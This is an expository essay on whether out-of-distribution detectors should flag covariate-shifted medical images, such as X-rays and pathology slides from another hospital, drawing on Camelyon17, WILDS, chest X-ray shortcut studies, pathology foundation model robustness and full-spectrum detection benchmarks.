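# Should out-of-distribution detection reject covariate shift? Rejection, robustness and the case of medical images from another hospital

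## What the dispute is about

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a model's training data, called the in-distribution (ID). A detector scores each input and flags it if the score is too unusual for ID data. In medicine, the software normally rejects a flagged image, which means it withholds its prediction and passes the image to a person. Researchers largely agree that a detector should flag an image whose true class is not among the model's labels. They disagree about whether it should flag an image that shows a disease covered by the training data but looks different because another hospital took it.

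Developers might train a classifier on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, to sort images into "no finding" and "disease", and someone might then run it on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses this pair, with about 130,000 CheXpert images for training and 25,000 MIMIC-CXR images as the shifted test set. The two labels are the same at both hospitals. The software could classify the Boston X-rays, since a tool that works at only one hospital is of little use, or it could refer them to a radiologist, since nobody has yet measured its error rate on them. A developer who wants the images classified tries to make the system insensitive to differences between scanners, while one who wants them referred needs a detector that responds to those differences.

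A model can face unfamiliar images even in the department that trained it. *CURE-OOD* (2026) points out that medical datasets often span many years, during which hospitals replace scanners, protocols and reconstruction software.

### Two kinds of shift

Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its label. The joint distribution factorises as $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, and covariate shift is the case in which only the second factor changes. In the form that *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives, with $s$ for the source of the training data and $t$ for the target:

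$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$$

Semantic shift occurs when some test inputs have a true label outside $\mathcal{Y}$, the set of training labels. Whether this happens depends partly on how the developers defined the classes. Tuberculosis is a new class for a model trained only on "healthy" and "pneumonia", but it falls under "disease" in the CheXpert example.

Published formulas for semantic shift tend to cover more than the appearance of new classes, which is what the term is meant to describe. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write it as $P(Y) \neq P'(Y)$ in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the survey from which much of this vocabulary comes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write it as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Read literally, the first formula covers a hospital with twice as much pneumonia, and the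 second covers a hospital whose radiologists use a different grading scale, though neither hospital has new classes. Both teams make clear in their text that they mean new classes.

### What strict covariate shift implies

Suppose all errors cost the same. The best possible classifier then picks, for each image, the most probable label:

$$f^*(x) = \arg\max_y P(y \mid x)$$

This expression does not contain $P(X)$. So if only $P(X)$ changes, the best classifier for hospital A is also the best for hospital B on every image $x$ that both hospitals could produce. There is no reason in principle to reject such an image just because hospital B produces similar images more often.

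Accuracy can still fall. Suppose the best possible classifier is right on 98% of clear images and 60% of ambiguous ones, and that 80% of hospital A's images are clear but only 40% of hospital B's are. Its accuracy falls from about 90% at hospital A to about 75% at hospital B, where no other classifier could do better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a diagram in which the true boundary between two classes stays fixed and the data points move closer to it. A drop in accuracy at a new site is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the wrong rule.

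A real model also differs from $f^*$. It has limited capacity and a finite training set, and it may perform poorly on kinds of image that were rare at hospital A but are common at hospital B. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes one standard remedy, which is to weight each training image by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ so that training concentrates on the kinds of image hospital B will send. This requires images from hospital B, and the ratio is defined only where $p_s(x)$ is above zero.

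The argument no longer applies where $p_s(x)$ is zero. $P(Y \mid X)$ is still equal at both hospitals by definition, but nobody has observed its value there. Two classifiers can agree on every image from hospital A and disagree on every image from hospital B's scanner, and the training data give no grounds for choosing between them. Castro and colleagues say there is no guarantee about extrapolation to kinds of variation missing from the training data. Choosing a classifier therefore requires something else, usually an assumption that certain features, such as sharpness or overall brightness, have no bearing on the diagnosis. Domain generalisation, which means training a model on data from one or more hospitals so that it should work at a hospital it has no data from, depends on such assumptions. For images, $p_s(x)$ may be zero over most of the space. Two scanners with different noise might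 produce almost no images that match pixel for pixel, so whether the hospitals "overlap" depends on which differences one has already decided to ignore.

The OOD literature often uses "covariate shift" more loosely. Yang and colleagues use it to mean a change in $P(X)$ while the label space stays the same. They do not require $P(Y \mid X)$ to stay the same, and their examples include changes of style and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a model. Under this usage, any change of appearance that leaves the official label unchanged counts as covariate shift.

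The difference matters most when the change destroys information. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ordinary photographs on a screen in a dark room and rephotographed them under different lighting and camera settings, for 202,000 pictures in all. Each picture keeps the label of its original, even though some lost the essential visual features. A nearly black frame labelled "dog" is covariate shift in the loose sense, but "dog" is hardly more probable than many other labels given that frame alone, so the strict argument for classifying it does not apply.

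### What changes between two hospitals

The phrase "another hospital" covers several kinds of change. Castro and colleagues separate them by adding a third variable, $Z$, for the patient's actual anatomy, which the image measures imperfectly. They also distinguish them by the direction of causation. The image causes the label when an annotator outlines a tumour on the scan, but when the label comes from a biopsy, the disease causes both the label and the image's appearance. The last column below applies the strict definition to their five types.

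| Type of shift | What changes | Examples | Strict covariate shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P(X \mid Z)$ | scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | Yes if the label comes from the image; otherwise often not |
| Population | $P(Z)$ | age, sex, ethnicity, diet | Yes, when the image causes the label |
| Prevalence | $P(Y)$ | how common the disease is | No |
| Manifestation | $P(Z \mid Y)$ | how the disease shows in the body | No, in general |
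| Annotation | $P(Y \mid X)$ | grading scale, annotator experience | No |

Most people who speak of covariate shift between hospitals have acquisition shift in mind, but it does not fit the term neatly. Castro and colleagues use "covariate shift" for population shift and call the scanner case "domain shift". They introduced $Z$ to keep the two apart. If the label comes from a laboratory test and a new scanner shows healthy tissue in the grey that used to indicate fluid, the same image now points to a different label, so $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed. When labels are extracted from radiology reports, as in CheXpert, the causal direction is unclear because the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

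Prevalence shift, a change in how common a disease is, can make a model's predictions wrong even when every image looks familiar. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. At a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, the probability that a patient with the shadow has pneumonia is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%. Where one patient in twenty has pneumonia, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. The more likely diagnosis for the same image therefore changes from pneumonia to no pneumonia. A detector that examines images one at a time has no basis for flagging the image, and robustness to scanner differences would not help either. Correcting for the new base rate solves the problem, but requires knowing that rate.

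These changes occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* finds all five relevant to a mammography model from Duke University. In the Duke test set, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. The model performed worse at the other sites, and with so many differences at once, it is hard to attribute the drop to any one of them. Castro and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model that learns from sharp images of mostly young men on a 3-tesla research scanner, and that clinics then use with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Age and image quality changed together, so the model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer.

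A change of scanner can be isolated, at least roughly. The calibration study that pairs CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR lists scanner, prevalence and population as all shifting between those datasets, but it also includes a mammography task for which it lists only the scanner. Most claims about "data from another hospital" rest on the first kind of comparison, in which several factors shift at once.

### How a detector works and how researchers score it

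Most detectors give each input an abnormality score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The usual baseline, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2017, uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The softmax is a classifier's last step, which turns its raw outputs into class probabilities, and MSP is the largest of these. A low MSP suggests an unusual input, so one minus MSP can serve as the score.

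Researchers evaluate a detector on two groups of images, those it should keep and those it should flag. For example, twenty images to keep might have abnormality scores from 0.02 to 0.40 in steps of 0.02, and five images to flag might have scores of 0.09, 0.25, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.48.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen image that should be flagged has a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen image that should be kept. With 5 images to flag and 20 to keep, there are 100 pairs. The five images to flag outscore 4, 12, 19, 20 and 20 of the others, for a total of 75 pairs and an AUROC of 75%. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50% on average.

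FPR95 fixes the threshold instead. At a threshold of 0.38, the detector keeps 95% (19 of 20) of the images it ought to keep. It misses two of the five images it should flag, because they score below 0.38, so FPR95 is 40%. The threshold can also be set so that the detector catches at least 95% of the images to flag, with false alarms counted among the rest. With these scores, the detector must then flag everything above 0.08, which includes 16 of the 20 images to keep, so FPR95 is 80%. Both conventions are in use. The preprint of the survey, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), treats normal inputs as the positive class, and the journal version treats anomalies as positive. The choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC, so a reader has to check which group each paper holds at 95%.

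The larger choice is which images to count as out-of-distribution, and it is made before any of this arithmetic. Suppose the five images are pneumonia X-rays from the other hospital, and the detector flags three of them at a threshold of 0.38. If images from the new hospital count as out-of-distribution, the detector has caught three and missed two, but if they count as in-distribution, it has raised three false alarms and correctly accepted two.

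Papers from 2026 differ on whether covariate-shifted images count as out-of-distribution (OOD). *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, as in-distribution and counts several altered versions of ImageNet among the data to detect, including the rephotographed pictures of Baek and colleagues. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reserves the term OOD for unknown classes. It calls images of known classes under new weather or sensor noise "covariate-shifted ID" and treats flagging them as an error. An improvement in AUROC under one paper's definition could easily be a deterioration under the other's.

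### The passage that named the controversy

Yang and colleagues wrote their survey to distinguish five tasks that researchers kept confusing, including OOD detection. They say that mainstream OOD detection targets semantic shift. They acknowledge that some researchers also try to detect covariate shift, arguing that it usually causes a significant drop in performance and that the system should therefore identify and reject the inputs. Yang and colleagues consider this reasonable for some tasks, mostly high-risk or privacy-sensitive ones. In general, though, they call it "controversial" in relation to OOD generalisation, which aims to keep predictions correct when inputs change but classes do not.

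The two kinds of shift should get different treatment by default because rejecting an image from an unknown class loses no correct answer, since every label the model can give is wrong. A covariate-shifted image still has a correct label among the model's classes, and a model that generalises may well predict it. A drop in average performance does not justify rejecting the whole group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% at the new hospital, a detector that flags every image from there discards four correct answers for every error it prevents. This reasoning also motivates failure-based definitions, such as the one in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023), under which whether to reject an input depends on whether the deployed model can handle it.

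Yang and colleagues then offer a second definition, which they credit to Pleiss and colleagues (2019), in which OOD detection aims to detect inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For ordinary image classification, this again means detecting semantic shift. But they name exceptions where any change in $P(X)$ should count as OOD: game-playing systems tied to one environment, privacy-sensitive applications, and medical image classification. They write that models in medicine should be very conservative and predict only for samples "exactly from the training distribution".

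The survey that most firmly makes semantic shift the target of detection makes an exception for the case of the two hospitals. I would not put too much weight on this exception, which takes up part of one sentence and rests on a single reference. Applied literally, it would rule out using a classifier at any hospital but its own, and perhaps at its own after a scanner upgrade. The definition also combines two different conditions, that a model *cannot* generalise and that it "does not want" to. Labelled images from Boston would settle whether a model can generalise there. "Does not want" can only describe the people who deploy the model, and what they want depends on how serious an error would be and whether a radiologist is free to take the referrals.

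The journal version kept the sentence with "controversial", the definition and the medical exception nearly intact after peer review. The heading changed from "Extension of OOD Detection" to "To Generalize, or To Detect?", and a new remark, citing Averly and Chao, says that a robust model should generalise to covariate-shifted examples and a weak one should reject them. The journal version also explains why OpenOOD, the benchmark suite the authors lead, has no setting for pure covariate shift. They left it out to avoid encouraging too much emphasis on detecting such shift, and they point to evidence that most existing detectors react more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. They favour "full-spectrum" detection, in which covariate-shifted images of known classes count as in-distribution.

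Their framework includes detectors of unfamiliar scanners, but under the name sensory anomaly detection rather than OOD detection. These detectors flag inputs whose $P(X)$ has changed while the classes have not, and are typically used for industrial inspection and forgery detection. A hospital that wants an alarm for a new scanner could ask for one.

### How later work defines the task

Surveys since then have not agreed on what "OOD" means. Tamang and colleagues call test data OOD whenever its joint distribution differs from that of the training data, so their categories include both "OOD with covariate shift" and "OOD with semantic shift". The methods they review for covariate shift are transfer learning, domain adaptation and domain generalisation, which are all ways to go on predicting, so calling another hospital's images OOD does not mean rejecting them. Tamang and colleagues want models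 that can both generalise and reject. In practice their position is close to that of Yang and colleagues, except that they apply "OOD" to all shifted data rather than only to the inputs a detector should flag.

Hodge and colleagues come from safety engineering and start from the operational design domain, the written specification of the conditions under which a system may operate. OOD detection is meant to detect when the system has left this domain. They also count as OOD, relative to the model, regions inside the specification that the training data cover badly. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may still be OOD for the model. Their review describes covariate shift as a source of such problems, through faulty sensors, unexpectedly heavy fog, or biased sampling. For X-rays, this approach makes the answer depend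 on how the specification is written. If it names one scanner model, an image from a different scanner model is outside the domain. If it specifies only "adult chest X-rays", the image is inside, though possibly in a part that nobody has tested.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) updates the five-task framework for models that learn from images and text together. It concludes that OOD detection and anomaly detection are the demanding problems that remain, and reports that definitions and benchmarks have changed again.

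Research papers differ just as much. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adopts the strict definition of covariate shift, in which the conditional label distribution stays the same, but still classifies it as OOD alongside semantic shift. Papers can evidently agree on this definition and still disagree about how to handle the shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) treats the question as open, but favours detection when a change in appearance makes the classification task ill-posed even though the set of labels is unchanged. On this view, covariate shifts lie on a continuum from harmless corruption to artefacts that make a prediction meaningless, with no generally accepted point at which a model should reject an input rather than be robust to the shift.

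## Camelyon17: one hospital's slides as a test of robustness and as a target for rejection

Camelyon17 contains slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals in the Netherlands. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) holds out one hospital and scores a tumour classifier on its accuracy on that hospital's images. *Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2022) holds out what is almost certainly the same hospital, but treats its images as out-of-distribution and scores detectors on flagging them. A system that classified all of these images correctly and flagged none would get a perfect score on the first test and fail the second.

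### The fifth hospital as a test of robustness

WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice. For its version of Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues cut about 450,000 small patches from 50 whole-slide images (digital scans of entire glass slides), ten from each hospital. Pathologists had already outlined the tumours, and a patch counts as "tumour" if any pixel in its central square lies inside an outline.

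This is close to covariate shift in the strict sense. The labels come from the images themselves, and Koh and colleagues kept equal numbers of tumour and normal patches at every hospital, so tumour prevalence does not differ. Patients may still differ between hospitals, but earlier work attributes most of the variation in these slides to staining, the dyeing of tissue to make cells visible under a microscope.

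Three hospitals supply 302,436 patches for training. A fourth supplies 34,904 for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and a fifth supplies 85,054 for the final test. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. They measure in-distribution accuracy on another 33,560 patches from the same 30 slides used in training. This probably overstates that accuracy a little, because patches from new slides at the same hospitals would differ more from the training patches.

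The table shows the percentage of patches classified correctly, averaged over ten training runs, with standard deviations in parentheses. Guessing would score 50%. The last three columns show results for methods designed to cope with distribution shift.

| Source of the patches | Ordinary training | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2 (5.2) | 95.4 (3.6) | 93.7 (5.2) | 91.6 (7.7) |
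| Fourth hospital | 84.9 (3.1) | 86.2 (1.4) | 85.5 (2.2) | 86.2 (1.4) |
| Fifth hospital | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) |

With ordinary training, the error rate rises from about 7% at the training hospitals to about 30% at the fifth. At the fourth hospital it is only 15%, partly because training stops when accuracy there is highest. So the error rate at one outside hospital can be a poor predictor of the rate at another.

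The ten runs differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting weights. The standard deviation at the fifth hospital is 6.4 points, so two runs of identical code can easily differ there by nine or ten points. Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good runs from training and validation data alone. This is an imperfect example of how training data from one set of hospitals may not determine a classifier's behavior at another, because the runs also vary by 5.2 points on the training hospitals.

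Koh and colleagues checked whether the fifth hospital's patches are simply harder to classify, which a better model couldn't fix. They moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, though the moved slide held only about 6% of the hospital's patches. The original model therefore did worse mostly because it hadn't been trained on slides that look like this hospital's.

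### What domain generalisation methods try to do

A hospital that has just bought the software may have no labelled slides to contribute. Domain generalisation methods therefore try to get the benefit using only the training hospitals. CORAL does this by aligning features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image just before it chooses a class. If $\mu_a$ and $C_a$ are the mean and covariance of the features at hospital $a$, the version in WILDS minimises, in outline,

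$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{a<b}\left(\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2 + \lVert C_a-C_b\rVert^2\right)$$

The second term penalises the network for representing the hospitals differently, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Once the features are similar at all three training hospitals, the classifier can no longer rely on differences between those hospitals, and a new hospital's images may produce similar features too. IRM instead penalises features for which the best classifier differs between hospitals. Group DRO concentrates training on the hospital where the model currently does worst.

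Features aligned across three hospitals may not align at a fourth with a different stain. Alignment can also do harm when hospitals differ for medical reasons. A hospital with twice as many tumours should produce a different distribution of features, and forcing it to match the others would erase real information. CORAL avoids this second problem in WILDS because the class sizes are equal, but it still did badly. It beat ordinary training by 1.3 points at the fourth hospital and lost by 10.8 at the fifth, and the second gap is too large to be explained by the choice of seeds. The smaller deficit of Group DRO could easily be chance. When Koh and colleagues tuned CORAL on the fourth hospital, the weakest penalty they tried worked best, so more alignment did not help even there.

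Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz had reached a similar conclusion on DomainBed, a collection of datasets for domain generalisation, where carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. They got better results when they used data from the training domains to choose between models, whereas Koh and colleagues did at least as well with data from a separate domain. Koh and colleagues suggest that this may be because DomainBed has few domains and they differ greatly, as cartoons do from photographs.

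Stain augmentation instead uses knowledge about the laboratory. The developer randomly changes the colours of each training patch and keeps its label, so the network learns that a pinker or bluer slide can still show the same tissue. A related technique, stain normalisation, converts all images to a standard colouring. Both require a person to decide in advance that these colour differences are irrelevant, whereas CORAL has to infer what is irrelevant from three hospitals. Koh and colleagues report that Tellez and colleagues (2019) used stain augmentation to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, on a different dataset made from the same slides.

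WILDS keeps a separate leaderboard for entries that use colour techniques or pre-trained networks, because its main purpose is to compare general algorithms. The 70.3% figure comes from a network trained from scratch without colour techniques, so it doesn't show the best a pathology department could have achieved, even in 2020.

### The fifth hospital as a target for rejection

Narayanaswamy and colleagues wanted a detector that could accompany a medical image classifier. They use an energy score, which they calculate from the classifier's raw outputs $F_k(x)$, one for each class $k$:

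$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k \exp F_k(x)$$

The energy is low when the network responds strongly to at least one class, and the detector flags images whose energy is high. Training also uses artificial inliers, which should get low energy, and artificial outliers, which should get high energy. The inliers are points drawn from the edges of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to each class's features. The outliers are severely corrupted training images, made for instance by cutting an image into 16 pieces and shuffling them.

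Most of Narayanaswamy and colleagues' experiments concern new diseases and images of the wrong kind, such as an X-ray sent to a skin-lesion classifier. Camelyon17 appears in an appendix as an example of covariate shift. "Following standard practice", they treat hospital 5 as out-of-distribution and use the remaining hospitals to train and validate the detectors. They do not describe the hospital further, so its identification as the WILDS test hospital rests on its number and their use of WILDS data. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had already used the WILDS split, with the same 85,054 patches from a single hospital as its out-of-distribution test. But the standard practice in WILDS was to hold that hospital out to test whether a classifier still labels its patches correctly, whereas Narayanaswamy and colleagues test whether a detector rejects them.

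They report that their method improves on the alternatives by roughly 7 to 35% in AUROC, and show the individual scores only in a bar chart. If those are percentage points, the weakest alternative scored at most about 65%, where 50% is chance, so at least one published type of detector could barely distinguish the hospital that Koh and colleagues had chosen because it looked the most distinctive. They also test whether detectors trained on colon tissue flag Camelyon17 patches, and their method gets an AUROC of 92.5%. That test is less contentious, since none of the colon model's labels is correct for a lymph node.

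An AUROC for flagging hospital 5 does not reveal whether flagging it is a good idea. That depends on how often the classifier would have been wrong, which Narayanaswamy and colleagues do not report for these patches. The WILDS accuracies allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a pathologist labels referred patches correctly, and that the choice is between referring everything from the hospital and referring nothing. If the model's accuracy is $a$, referral pays when

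$$\frac{\text{cost of an error}}{\text{cost of a referral}} > \frac{1}{1-a}$$

At 70.3% accuracy, referring the hospital's patches is better than accepting the model's predictions if an error is more than about 3.4 times as bad as a referral. That threshold rises to nearly 6 when one of the hospital's slides is added to the training set and accuracy reaches 82.9%, and it is about 15 at the 93.2% accuracy the model achieves on familiar hospitals. A department that considers an error five times as bad as a referral should therefore reject the hospital's patches before the slide is added and accept them afterwards, though the other nine slides have not changed. Whether to reject the patches depends on how well the current model generalises, so it can't be decided by giving the hospital a fixed "out-of-distribution" label.

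### Why the failure can be silent

The calculation requires the model's accuracy at the new hospital, which nobody knows at first. The model still returns a confident-looking answer for every image. A study of chest X-rays shows that a good result on held-out images from the training hospitals can mislead developers about how well the model will do elsewhere.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUROC of 93.1% on new images from those two sites and 81.5% on the Indiana images. AUROC here measures how well the model ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without, not how well a detector flags unfamiliar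 inputs.

The 93.1% was already inflated. Tested on each training site separately, the same network scored 80.5% at Mount Sinai and 73.3% at the NIH. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. In the pooled test set, roughly three quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares contain a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai and a negative from the NIH. Zech and colleagues tried a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It gets all of those cross-hospital pairs right, does no better than chance on pairs from the same hospital, and scored 86.1% overall.

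A network can follow the same rule if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to indicate left and right were a strong clue. Cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

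To test whether prevalence was responsible, they built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of the two sites and the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each site.

| Prevalence in the training data | AUROC at the two training sites | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
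| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 89.9% | 64.1% |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 84.9% | 68.3% |

When prevalence was equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the internal test data. As prevalence became more unequal, the internal score rose and a gap appeared between it and the Indiana score. A developer who looked only at the internal score would have preferred the models that relied most on the shortcut. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the gap within each row is better established than the differences between rows in the last column.

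The sites also differed in other ways. The software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had only raised the possibility, and most of the hospital's X-rays came from portable machines used on very ill inpatients. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these causes. The engineered training sets are their strongest evidence because they hold the hospitals fixed and vary the prevalence.

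The study supports flagging every image from an unfamiliar site, as a precaution, until someone has checked the model there. It gives less support to treating an unfamiliar appearance as a sign of failure. Models trained on only the NIH or only Mount Sinai showed no statistically significant drop in Indiana, though the hospital-recognition network correctly identified 96% of Indiana's images. That network had seen labelled Indiana images in training, which a detector meeting a new hospital would not have. Images can also differ systematically within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency-department portable X-rays without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

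### Do newer pathology models still recognise the hospital?

The WILDS networks were trained on a few dozen slides. Pathology departments now have access to foundation models, large networks trained on huge collections of unlabelled tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. A foundation model turns each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a much simpler classifier can use. Because these models are trained on images from so many laboratories, one might have expected them to stop responding to the stain or scanner.

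Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that the foundation models' embeddings still contained distinct hospital signatures, which could bias predictions. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strong these signatures were in ten public models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's embeddings of 2,000 patches, which covered five types of cancer and five medical centres. The classifiers identified the centre with 93 to 99% accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69 to 83%.

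They also looked at which patches the models place close together. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{number of neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts summed over all patches. If the average patch has 30 neighbours of its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. A newer version was not always an improvement: Phikon scored 0.84 and its successor, Phikon-v2, 0.74.

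To see whether this affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. For two cancer types with patches from all five centres, they counted how often the neighbours responsible for a wrong answer came from the patch's own centre. The share would be 20% if the centre made no difference. With Phikon-v2, it was over 95% for the closest neighbours, so when the classifier was wrong, it was in effect matching patches by hospital instead of by tumour.

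It is reasonable for a model to represent the centre, since the images really do differ and a detector for unfamiliar hospitals would need that information. But results from De Jong and colleagues suggest that a diagnostic classifier can't easily ignore it, at least with training sets of this size. Patches that the neighbour method misclassified for centre-related reasons were also more likely to be misclassified by logistic regression, even though logistic regression can give little weight to any part of the embedding. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate medical information from information about the centre, because medically relevant properties are likely to correlate with the centre when hospitals treat different patients.

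Kömen and colleagues later evaluated 20 models. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), on a revised index where 1 means full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. Even stain normalisation combined with a statistical correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also compares 20 models and finds nearly the same ranking on three different benchmarks, so robustness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, whichever hospitals a test includes. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) points out that researchers often still test pathology models on slides from a single institution, so many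 evaluations would not measure robustness at all.

The most recent results are better. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that additional training aimed at stain and scanner differences raised the robustness index of every model tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. The models were tested on PathoROB, a benchmark that *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes as combining slides from 34 medical centres. The scores converged on about 0.9, and the largest gains came on Camelyon slides, but on one of the benchmark's three datasets the neighbours of a patch became slightly less likely to share its class.

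A higher index means that embeddings depend less on the hospital, but it does not directly measure the error rate at a new hospital. A department would still need some labelled slides of its own to set a referral policy. It would also need to repeat the check when it changed models, since referring every outside slide could be sensible with a network like the 2020 baseline but wasteful with a fine-tuned model from 2026.

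## A benchmark that counts other hospitals as in-distribution

A pathology department can measure a model's error rate on its own slides and then decide whether to refer them, but benchmark designers have to decide in advance, for every user, which images a detector should keep. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) includes images from other hospitals among those to keep.

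They oppose rejecting covariate shift because they see generalising beyond the training distribution as the main goal of machine learning. Rewarding a detector for flagging a change in contrast, lighting or viewpoint works against that goal, because the system then withholds its answer on images it was supposed to generalise to. Some benchmarks left such images out of the test, so a detector could get a perfect score and still flag every one of them in practice.

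This is a good argument about what a whole system should do. It is weaker as a rule for a particular detector because, as with the Camelyon17 slides, the right choice depends on how accurate the classifier is on the images in question. It therefore matters whether the benchmarks report that accuracy.

### Four groups of images

Full-spectrum detection divides test images into four groups. The detector should keep images from the training source and covariate-shifted ID images, which show known classes with a different appearance. It should flag near-OOD images, which show unknown classes that look similar to the training data, and far-OOD images, which show unknown classes that look very different from it. Yang and colleagues built three benchmarks with these groups. OBJECTS uses everyday photographs, and the table shows the other two.

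| Group | DIGITS | COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Training source | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain |
| Covariate-shifted ID | 26,032 photographed house numbers (SVHN), 9,298 postal digits (USPS) | 132 X-rays from ActualMed, 243 from Hannover Medical School |
| Near-OOD | Letters (notMNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) | 200 bone X-rays, 544 CT images |
| Far-OOD | Textures, objects, scenes | Digits, textures, objects |

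Yang is also the first author of the survey in which medical classifiers may reject any deviation from their training distribution. The 2022 paper cites the survey but doesn't mention this exception, and its medical benchmark contradicts it by penalizing detectors for flagging X-rays from Hannover.

### How the shifted images change the score

The effect of the shifted images is clearest on DIGITS, because Yang and colleagues also report scores without them. MSP, the baseline detector, separates notMNIST letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 88.77%. When the benchmark also counts the house numbers and postal digits as in-distribution, MSP's AUROC falls to 32.54%.

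AUROC compares every image to flag with every image to keep, so if the images to keep come from two sources, each pair involves one source or the other. The pooled AUROC is therefore the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of images:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{n_{\text{ID}}\,A_{\text{ID}} + n_{\text{cs}}\,A_{\text{cs}}}{n_{\text{ID}} + n_{\text{cs}}}$$

There are 10,000 MNIST test images and 35,330 shifted digits. Solving for the AUROC on the shifted digits alone gives

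$$A_{\text{cs}} = \frac{45{,}330 \times 32.54 - 10{,}000 \times 88.77}{35{,}330} \approx 16.6\%$$

Yang and colleagues do not report this figure. It follows from their numbers if they pooled by image and used the same classifier in both tests. In that case, the classifier was less confident about a shifted digit than about a letter in roughly 83% of pairs.

The formula also shows how much the pooled AUROC depends on the mix of test data. With only 1,000 shifted digits in the test, the same detector would have a pooled AUROC of about 82% instead of 32.54%. Reporting two separate AUROCs would have been more informative.

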